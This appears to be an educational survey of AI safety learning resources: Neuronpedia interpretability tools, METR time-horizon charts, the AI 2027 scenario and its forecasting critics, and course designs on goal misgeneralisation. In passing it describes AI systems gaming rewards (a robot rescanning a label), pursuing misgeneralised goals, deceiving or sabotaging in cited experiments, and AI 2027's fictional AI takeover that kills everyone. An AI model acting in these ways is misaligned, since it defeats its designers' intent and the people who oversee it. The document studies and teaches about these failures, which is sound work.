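A feature page describes one feature across many texts, while an attribution graph traces how the features active on a single prompt lead to the model's answer. To make a graph, software replaces parts of the model with a substitute built from features and estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the final word. For example, if a "Texas" feature has a strength of 5 and each unit adds 0.4 to the score for "Austin", the arrow between them has a weight of 2. The software then removes the features and arrows that matter least.

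Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The user groups related features in the graph and guesses that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with the idea of a capital to get Austin. The user then tests this guess by steering the model. When Lin turned down the "capital" group, the model answered "Texas". Turning down the "Texas" group produced "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a California feature produced "Sacramento".

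Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence" but not proof, which seems right. A model that had only memorised "Austin" as the end of that sentence would be unlikely to switch to another state's capital. But this demonstration used a tidy prompt. Birardi and Paulo point out in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that graphs for short prompts can still contain thousands of features, and that researchers often don't test the features' labels by intervening in the model.

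Software can help with the grouping. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, an automated method found the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. Those prompts were built to have a middle step, though, so the result doesn't show how well the method would do on an ordinary conversation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only "partially" revealing a model's steps. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report that Neuronpedia has since added graphs for one model that also help explain why the model drew on one word when processing another.

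### From a game to research infrastructure

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a game that needed no technical knowledge. Players wrote explanations of GPT-2 neurons, and a language model scored them. The game had pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Its first funding was a $2,500 grant through Manifund. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

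Despite that result, Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question. Machine labelling was also becoming cheap. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with an openly available model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Lin and the researcher Joseph Bloom turned the site into a tool for people who study SAEs. This made it far more useful to researchers but removed the part that complete beginners could most easily enjoy.

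The software and data have been open source since March 2025. Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users made almost 5,000 attribution graphs in roughly the first two weeks and that the site had reached 100,000 automated requests in a day. By November 2026, the site also covered 8.6 million individual neurons, with 1.3 million explanations from the community, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

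Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use the site and publish work on it. Anthropic and participants in its fellowship produced five of the nine releases that Neuronpedia features most prominently, so students who follow the home page will see a lot of Anthropic's research.

The models on Neuronpedia range from GPT-2 Small to recent ones such as Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all with public weights. Apart from some ready-made graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, students can't use the site to look inside the leading companies' best chatbots. The company Goodfire had withdrawn a similar SAE demonstration by February 2026, but Neuronpedia's code is open source, so anyone could run their own copy if the site closed.

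### An exercise in labelling a feature

The feature with the "user interfaces" label suits a classroom exercise. The teacher covers the label and asks students to read the top texts and write a one-sentence guess. Half the class might write "descriptions of user interfaces" and the other half, having looked at the promoted tokens, "places where an example comes next". Before testing anything, they write down what each guess predicts:

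| Text to test | If the feature is about interfaces | If it is about coming examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Click Save to close the settings window." | Active | Inactive |
| "Many birds cannot fly. Here is an" | Inactive | Active |
| "The menu has several buttons. Here is an" | Active | Active |
| "The river froze in January." | Inactive | Inactive |

Only the first two texts can help distinguish between the guesses. If all the top texts resemble the third, a student could read twenty of them and still pick the wrong label. If the feature is active only on the third text, that would suggest it requires both an interface and an upcoming example.

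After the test, students revise the label and write new texts to test it, since they have just changed the label to fit the old ones. The best new texts are close to the label's topic but outside it. For a Star Wars feature, a sentence about Spock is a harder test than one about soup. If the feature is active on both Spock and Obi-Wan, "science fiction characters" may be a better label.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows a similar procedure on a larger scale. One language model wrote each label, and another tested it on separate articles. The examples included texts that activated the feature weakly as well as strongly. Some negative examples activated a similar feature but not the one being tested.

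Students also need to know that some features have no good label. Kim and colleagues distinguish features whose pattern the label missed from features that have no pattern, and from pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily. A pattern may also have nothing to do with meaning. One of their examples is a feature that responds to the misspellings "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which would confuse anyone looking for a shared topic.

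### How accurate the labels are

The strongest examples are a small and unusual sample of the texts that activate a feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that the most interpretable features stayed easy to recognise from their strongest activations to their weakest, while accuracy at recognising the others dropped more sharply as activations weakened. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites earlier work in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed when researchers looked for examples in a different dataset.

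Automated labels can go wrong in the same way, because the language model that writes them usually works from mostly strong examples. It can also base a label on the wrong part of the text. Lin describes a feature that an older method labelled "citation numbers", even when using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In every example, the next token was the number 8. A newer method, which also shows the labelling model what comes next, produced the label "say 8".

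Researchers usually score a label by having another language model use it to predict which texts activate the feature. A feature whose label scores highly can still fail to activate on new texts that fit the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested for this by generating texts that should have activated each feature if its label was right. It found eight features with label scores above 0.9 that none of the new texts activated. For three of the eight, the test may have been at fault, because the generated passages started with the relevant words. Students can guard against this by putting a few ordinary words before the part they want to test.

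*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that the same label can accurately describe many features, and cites evidence that a high score doesn't necessarily predict what steering will do. Two students who each steer with a feature labelled "cats" could get quite different replies. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of claims about SAEs, repeats other researchers' advice to treat automated labels as hypotheses.

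### Doubts about the features themselves

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features. They created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on it. All four rebuilt the activity fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variation. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

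They then trained SAEs on real language models, holding some parts of each SAE at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. A page full of sensible labels is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the concepts the model uses. The result doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing, since training could still adjust the other parts.

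Researchers have disagreed more directly about steering. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that simple methods, including asking the model to mention a topic, worked better than steering with SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the benchmark had used poorly chosen features and labels. They matched features in a Gemma 2 model to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as a common method of retraining a model, though not as well as asking the model to mention the topic.

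Their reply is convincing about what good features can do. It doesn't show that the average Neuronpedia label is reliable, because they selected a small number of features, partly for their effect on the model's output. When they tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the results were largely consistent with AxBench's poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering "controlled damage" and think it more useful for research than for products. For students, it doesn't matter much that prompting works better, since a prompt can't show whether a feature's label is right.

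Many researchers have tried other methods. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that attempts to use SAEs for practical work such as AI lie detection generally did no better than simpler techniques. Neuronpedia added two alternatives in 2026. Natural language autoencoders translate a model's activity into English sentences, and the Jacobian lens lists concepts that a model seems to be using without writing them down. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* introduces the lens by asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a question whose unwritten step is "spider".

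The output of these methods is easier for a beginner to read but needs just as much checking, and a fluent sentence may be harder to doubt than a list of tokens. *J-Lens* tested the Jacobian lens on two sizes of GPT-2 and found that it did worse than an older method at every layer of the smaller model and at all but one layer of the larger. The lens may work better on newer and larger models.

### Neuronpedia in courses

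Northeastern University has students use Neuronpedia in a course on the inner workings of neural networks, and tells them they don't need to understand how researchers train SAEs. This is a reasonable way to get them steering models quickly, but a student who has never seen the loss function may not realise that the features depend on choices such as the size of the penalty. An interactive introduction from Google by Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) covers both training and steering. Lin also recommends *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, a two-part video series presented by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

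Some learners go on to do their own research. Lin and colleagues describe Zach Goldfine, who was studying interpretability through a curriculum called ARENA and built a tool for repeating published experiments on different models. Goldfine used it for a draft replication, in six open models, of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts. Goldfine is only one motivated learner, and had access to other resources besides Neuronpedia.

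No published study seems to have examined what students learn from Neuronpedia. Its usage figures don't help, because many requests come from researchers' programs. A teacher could get better evidence from the labelling exercise by having students label an unfamiliar feature before and after the course and checking how well their labels predict which new texts activate it.

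## Data explorers and scenario websites

Data explorers and scenario websites cover the progress of AI as a whole, whereas Neuronpedia lets people look inside one model at a time. Readers need a little mathematics to judge the charts and scenarios, because a small change in the growth rate makes a large difference within two years.

### What a learner can do with the data

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps public databases of AI models, chips, data centres and test scores. Visitors can filter its charts and download the data to make their own. Our World in Data, a site run with researchers at Oxford, is easier for beginners. It explains its charts in plain language, and many of them let readers use a slider to change the year or switch the axis scale. Many of its AI charts use Epoch's data, so the two sites are often not independent sources for the same trend.

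AI Digest makes demonstrations and interactive explainers. In its AI Village, several AI agents work on goals such as raising money for charity while visitors watch. Seeing an agent get stuck on an ordinary web form teaches visitors something about reliability that is hard to learn from a chart, though each such failure is only one anecdote.

The chart that learners are most likely to see comes from METR, which measures time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the test behind it "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI matters. Epoch's page about the chart, *METR Time Horizons*, takes its figures directly from METR, but it describes a model's score as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", which is a common misreading.

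### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task, checks for cheating and fits a curve to the results, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

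Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its horizon at 80% reliability is therefore 30 minutes.

Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks of about that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish a two-hour task much faster.

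### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, its length after t months is:

T(t) = T₀ × 2^(t/d)

T₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time in months. The best public model had a horizon of about 1 hour in March 2025. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon 20 months later would be 2^(20/3.6), or about 47 hours. With METR's older estimate of 7 months, it would be about 7 hours.

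*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Going from 1 hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, so the average over those 20 months was about 4.2 months per doubling. Starting from 50 minutes, the original estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would make it 4.0. The report's rate and this average can differ without contradiction because they rest on different tasks and dates.

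The estimated doubling time depends on the dates chosen, even when the tasks stay the same. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Anyone who quotes a doubling time should therefore give the period it covers.

An ordinary axis shows this kind of growth poorly. If 27 hours were 27 centimetres up the axis, one hour would be 1 centimetre up and one minute less than a fifth of a millimetre. The early years would look flat and the last year almost vertical. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 minute to 2 is as tall as the step from 16 hours to 32. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, and the line bends upwards if the doublings get faster.

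A logarithmic axis also makes large uncertainties look small. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers fewer than four doublings on the chart, but it runs from an afternoon's work to more than a week and a half of full-time work.

### What critics say about the chart

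METR (2026) put the usual error in its estimates at about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction, and said it was worse for the newest models. An error that size matters a lot when readers compare two rival models, but it is too small to explain a rise from one minute to 27 hours, which is nearly eleven doublings.

An early complaint was that METR had too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 that took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 scored, and pointed out that their topics were public, so companies could train for them. From May 2026, METR itself warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November report largely fixes the shortage by adding much longer tasks, but companies can still train models on similar work.

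The same critic argued that METR's curve makes a steady trend appear almost automatically, but this overstates the curve's effect. The curve converts test results into a horizon, which would not have risen if new models had solved no more tasks than old ones.

Another objection is about the vertical axis. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius, so such a chart can't show whether one improvement was really larger than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a case of this in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly any easier for AI than tasks that take 30, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The chart therefore probably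 overstates the progress models made in that early range. This doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, when the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

The most serious criticism, which METR accepts, is that its tasks are tidier than real work because a computer can check the answers. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to nine other benchmarks and found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

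Later evidence has strengthened this criticism. The November report included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own employees' use of AI. At 80% reliability, Naam's ratios imply time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolating benchmark scores to September gives 26.7 hours. The extrapolation looks too high, since METR's own figure of 27 hours in November was for 50% reliability, but even a fifth of it would be about 27 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the employees' requests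 to agents may be impossible for anyone to complete, which would widen the gap, though this probably doesn't explain all of it.

### How the AI 2027 website works

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns trends like METR's into a story. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable agents of mid-2025 to AI systems that take over the company's research. As the reader scrolls, figures beside the text change to match the date in the story. Footnotes give the reasons for particular claims, and separate forecasts cover computing power, timelines, how quickly AI takes over research, the goals AI systems might have, and security.

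Late in the story, the reader chooses between two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues development and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to systems that people can monitor better, and humanity survives, with a small group holding most of the power. The team wrote the race ending first, then added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

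The site has strengths as teaching material. Its claims are specific enough to be wrong, and the team behind it offered prizes for rival scenarios. But the argument is in the supplements, so a reader can easily finish the story without seeing it. Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it engaging, and the site credits him with "the fun parts of the story".

The two endings also cover a narrow range of possibilities, since superintelligence arrives quickly in both. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, has five scenarios with two endings each, including some in which progress levels off. A student who reads both sites will at least see that the speed of progress is an assumption.

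### The timelines model and its critics

One of the supplements estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods projected the growth of METR's time horizon until it reached the level the team assumed such a coder would need. The projection also allowed for AI speeding up research. The team ran the calculation many times with different values to get a range of dates.

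Much depended on the shape of the growth. In many of the runs, growth was superexponential, with each doubling taking about 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 5 months. The total time for endless doublings is then:

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The calculation doesn't use the starting horizon, so an AI model that begins at one minute gets there on the same day as one that begins at ten hours. Critics therefore said that the forecast's structure had determined its result. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, makes this case at length. A reader who had run the code wrote in *The practical value of flawed models* that they had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.

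A reasonable argument for some speeding up is that an agent able to manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, while going from one minute to two may require several. But this doesn't justify a particular rate, and the predicted date depends largely on the rate.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team admitted a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms and the conclusion that the model was bad. Its members have since moved somewhat towards the critics' view. In their August forecast revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would, and people strongly disagree about how far growth will speed up. The update added a method based on how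 much AI speeds up programmers and another based on revenue.

The shorter doubling times since 2024 are consistent with both a growth rate that keeps rising and a single change from one steady rate to a faster one, so they don't settle the argument.

### How the predictions compare with events

The team's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 within months of publication, according to *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. By the start of 2026, his median was late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought that forward to mid-2028. These dates concern slightly different milestones, so plotting them as one line would be misleading.

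In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the scenario's first nine months. They judged that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which one year of the story would take about 18 months. They later raised the figure to about 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they had predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

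They graded their own predictions, and averaging the same results differently gives 75% or 84% instead of 65%. But they published each prediction and its outcome in a spreadsheet, so anyone can redo the grading.

The time-horizon prediction is harder to score because the team drew its curve incorrectly. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted that GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against AI 2027, whose curve reached four hours by the end of the year. The comparison was fair to the published chart, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was 66% as fast as the drawn curve showed and 104% as fast as their model had implied.

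Then, in November 2026, the forecasts changed sharply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's best guess was that AI progress at Anthropic had reached about twice its earlier rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself, which would put events five months ahead of AI 2027. They all now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

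Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with its most aggressive settings. That surprise is a reason to distrust the model as well as to expect faster progress. Outsiders also can't easily check the METR assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress with other trend lines and with none, and found that a one-off jump followed by a smaller acceleration also fitted well. Teachers could show students the points without a line too, so that they have to decide for themselves what trend there is.

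Other events are consistent with the scenario's direction but don't confirm its ending. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled person a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. As of December 2026, AI 2027 had predicted faster progress than occurred on several 2025 measures and had been roughly right about the spread of coding agents. Its claims about superintelligence remained untested.

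In the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", so a class should judge whether the plan is wise and feasible rather than whether it has come true. A commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that politicians would get through a scenario that mentions acausal trade, an obscure idea from decision theory.

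### What a vivid story does to a reader's estimates

People often judge a prediction more likely when it includes more detail, although adding detail can never raise its probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, about events that might happen in 1983. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14% on average. The other group put the chance of such a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland at 0.47%, although both events can't happen unless the break does.

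Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. The psychologist John Carroll found in 1978 that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought a Carter victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. But Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that imagining a disease with hard-to-picture symptoms made people think they were less likely to catch it. A scenario might therefore make an outcome seem less likely to readers who struggle to picture it.

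None of these experiments used a long scenario with footnotes, and no published experiment seems to have measured how reading AI 2027 affects people's estimates. Some readers have good reason to raise their estimates. Someone who had never considered that AI might speed up AI research, for example, has learned of a new route to the outcome. But it is a mistake to become more confident because the story includes convincing details about spies and data centres, since each detail is another thing that has to happen for the story to come true.

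### A forecasting exercise

Students can test their own judgement by writing a forecast before they see METR's chart. The teacher explains what a time horizon is, tells them that the best public model's was about 1 hour in March 2025 and asks them to estimate the figure for November 2026. Each student writes a best guess, a range they are 80% sure contains the answer and a sentence of reasoning.

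Because the chart is logarithmic, it makes sense to score the guesses in doublings:

error = log₂(guess / actual)

| Guess | Where it comes from | Error against 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | Doubling every 7 months | 1.9 doublings too low |
| 24 hours | Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | 0.2 doublings too low |
| 47 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | 0.8 doublings too high |

Cotra made the forecast in January 2026, when the best model was already at about five hours, which was an advantage over the students. By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative, but METR's November figure fell well inside the original range of 15 to 40 hours. The change of tasks may be part of the reason.

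The class should also count how many of the ranges contain 27 hours. If students were as accurate as they claimed, about eight in ten would. A much lower share would mean the class was overconfident, even if some students' best guesses were close.

Some students will already know the answer, so the teacher should follow this with a forecast of METR's next result. The class has to agree in advance which set of tasks and which reliability level will count, or people will argue about the result. Before this second forecast, half the class could read the opening of AI 2027 and the other half a plain list of the same predictions. If the students who read the story give clearly higher figures, that is some evidence that the story influenced them, though one class is too small to prove much.

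## How explainers are used in courses, fellowships and self-study

In AI safety courses with public reading lists, explainers make up a small part of the required work. Teachers mostly use them to introduce a topic.

### What the courses assign

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit based in London, runs free online courses, and student groups in other countries reuse its material. Ten lessons of its *Technical AI Safety* course have a total of 39 required items, five of which are explainer videos. Eight lessons from an earlier 2026 version of its *AGI Strategy* course have 27 required items, of which only AI in Context's film about *AI 2027* is clearly an explainer video.

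Student groups assign videos too. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group, and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) runs a fellowship on AI policy. In the weeks listed as required below, each program has four main items, one of which is a video.

| Course | When | Explainer | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Technical AI Safety | Unit 1 | Rational Animations on specification gaming, and AI in Context's Grok film | Yes |
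| BlueDot Impact, Technical AI Safety | Unit 2 | Rational Animations on a mistake in training GPT-2 | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact, Technical AI Safety | Unit 4 | Rational Animations on what neural networks learn | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact, Technical AI Safety | Unit 5 | Robert Miles on using dangerous AI safely | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact, AGI Strategy | Unit 2 | AI Digest's interactive page on time horizons | No |
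| BlueDot Impact, AGI Strategy | Unit 3 | AI in Context's *AI 2027* film | Only in one of several options |
| MIT AI Alignment | Week 0 | 3Blue1Brown on neural networks, about two hours | No, the whole week is optional |
| MIT AI Alignment | Week 3 | Miles on mesa-optimisers | Yes |
| AISST | Week 1 | First 12.5 minutes of a 3Blue1Brown video | Yes |

These courses are a convenience sample, chosen because their lists are public and easy to find, so the counts don't show what is typical. None of the required items is recognisably an aisafety.info answer, and the only interactive page is optional.

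University courses vary more in how they use explainers. Stanford (2024) built its course CS120 mainly on research papers, with weekly quizzes on the lectures and required readings. The quizzes included optional readings only if a lecture had covered them, so a student could skip an optional video without losing quiz marks. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of teaching notes on an Australian National University website, presents three videos in a row based on an influential 2024 article about the future of AI.

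### What teachers use them for

Most of the required videos come first in their lists, giving students a concrete case before the technical material. BlueDot Impact's lesson on training models with human feedback opens with the GPT-2 video, about a coding mistake that made the model write obscene text. Students therefore see one way such training can go wrong before they reach a technical explanation and then an article on the method's problems.

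The lesson on interpretability also starts with a video but ends with an article critical of the field, "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability". Both are part of the lesson's 35 minutes of required material. In another course, BlueDot Impact made the same video optional and required four written pieces.

Videos can also prepare students for hard papers. MIT AI Alignment puts Miles's 2021 video before three reports of experiments on models that deceive or sabotage. The week's objectives include goal misgeneralisation, but the two main papers on it, both from 2022, are only further reading. Students probably have to rely mostly on the video to understand the idea, and it came out too early to describe either paper.

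Sometimes a video is an alternative to reading. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, an older lesson on goal misgeneralisation that is still online, offers "less technical readers" a video on inner misalignment alongside a research paper called "The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective". This keeps beginners in the course. But the paper also covers how a wrong goal could lead an AI system to seek power, and if half the group watched the video instead, they may not be able to discuss that part together. The facilitator could ask someone who read the paper to summarise it first.

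Teachers can also give students something to criticise. In BlueDot Impact's *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, learners read OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra as if they had to brief someone important the next day. They look for the evidence behind OpenAI's claims and note what the company places prominently, words vaguely or leaves out. They then use a template to evaluate at least one claim. OpenAI's report isn't an explainer, but the same exercise would work well with Drew Spartz's blackmail video, because its list of sources lets students check each claim.

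In an option about the concentration of power, BlueDot Impact paired the *AI 2027* film with an article on how a small group could use AI to seize power. This pairing directs attention to who controls AI, which matters even if the film's dates are wrong. The previous unit required a piece on what the scenario's authors and their critics agree about, so learners had already met the dispute over it. A longer dissection of *AI 2027* was optional.

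### A session on goal misgeneralisation

A teacher can build a one-hour session around the CoinRun experiment, using the researchers' own clips, and ask one question a week later. Nobody seems to have tested this exact session, and the findings behind its steps come from other subjects.

Students spend the first five minutes writing an answer to a question: "A game-playing agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. Someone now moves the coin to the middle. What will the agent do, and why?" Some will probably say it will go to the coin, because the coin earned the reward. Others may expect it to wander about in confusion. The teacher keeps both answers for later, because students in a study by Muller and colleagues learned far more from physics videos that raised common mistakes and corrected them than from videos that did not.

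The teacher then shows the agent in training and stops before the clip with the moved coin. During the pause, students list every goal that fits what they've seen, such as getting the coin, running right or touching the end wall. In Welhaf and colleagues' experiment, questions during a lecture reduced mind wandering but didn't raise test scores, so the pause is useful mainly for the list. When the agent runs past the coin, students can see that it is pursuing another goal on their list. This part takes ten minutes.

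For the next fifteen minutes, the class reads the abstract of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Students get two questions, because Krebs and colleagues found that a video helped people learn from a later text only if they also had questions to think about. The first is which kinds of failure the researchers distinguish, which the abstract answers. The second is whether anyone could work out from the clips how often the problem occurs. They couldn't, because the researchers cherry-picked the clips.

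Twenty minutes then go to a new case. Google DeepMind has a quiz that asks learners to classify alignment failures. A teacher can write a similar one about a single machine, so that students can't guess from the subject. In this one, the designers of a hospital robot want it to bring medicine to the patient named on the label:

| What happens | Type of failure |
|---|---|
| In training, the robot earned its reward for reaching the right patient, who was always in the bed nearest the door. In a new ward, it steers neatly around obstacles and gives the medicine to whoever is in that bed. | Goal misgeneralisation |
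| The designers reward every scan of a label at a bedside. The robot scans the same label fifty times. | Specification gaming |
| In a ward with shiny floors, the robot drives into a wall. | Lack of skill |

When the class next discusses how to prevent the first failure, someone will probably propose training the robot in wards where the right patient is in a different bed. That would separate the two goals, but if the right patient had also always been the only one awake, the robot might now look for whoever is awake. BlueDot's older lesson includes the question of whether adversarial training (training a system on cases chosen to make it fail) completely solves goal misgeneralisation. The robot example illustrates why it may not, since designers have more trouble ruling out a wrong goal they haven't thought of.

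Students may feel less confident after this exercise, as Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's trainee teachers did after applying a video's content to new cases. In the last ten minutes, the teacher can have students correct the answers they wrote at the start.

The delayed question should use a different case: "An agent learned a route by following an expert. It now follows someone who keeps taking wrong turns. What goal might it have learned, and how would you check?" Muller and colleagues tested students right after the video, so the students' large gains may have faded. The question could easily be added to a weekly quiz like Stanford's.

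### Learning alone

BlueDot's main courses combine two to three hours of reading and writing with a two-hour discussion among about eight people, led by someone who works on AI safety. Its self-paced introductions have no such discussion, so nobody will notice if a learner has misunderstood something.

*Superintelligence?*, a critique of the *AI 2027* film in an online portfolio hosted by the University of Texas, shows what a discussion could add. It explains in plain words how a language model predicts text, then names two obstacles to the future the film depicts: models can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and extra computing power will soon bring little improvement. The critique is good practice because it identifies particular premises to reject.

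But the writer asserts that AGI "cannot be limited by context" without explaining why. Someone in a discussion group might have pointed out that people do research with very limited memories. The writer also dismisses the idea that the world will end in two years, although the scenario gave 2027 as a plausible year for very powerful AI, not for the end of the world. The sudden plateau that the writer expected hasn't come.

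People studying alone can get some feedback by publishing their explanations. In Harvard's course CS 2881R, a group of students writes a public blog post on each week's material (Jay, Natalia and Atticus, *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*). A self-taught learner could do the same on a forum, but might not get a reply from anyone knowledgeable.

Self-study guides differ in how much they tell people to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *How to Engage with the Curriculum* labels each outside resource with its topics, prerequisites and expected time, and tells readers which parts to study. It also asks them to do the exercises as they appear rather than at the end. The handwritten labels provide part of what Arbital's software was meant to provide automatically.

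ARENA, which teaches programming skills for technical safety research, leaves more decisions to the learner. It put its material online because it had far more applicants than places on its in-person programme. People can work at their own pace and form study groups on Slack. This suits people who know what they need, but beginners have to decide what to skip before they know what each part is for.

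One learner's log, *ARENA learning experience*, records 42.7 hours of study, including 8.7 on the opening chapter. The learner skipped an exercise on ray tracing, a graphics technique, judging it too advanced to be necessary. An instructor could have confirmed that the exercise was unnecessary or explained its purpose.

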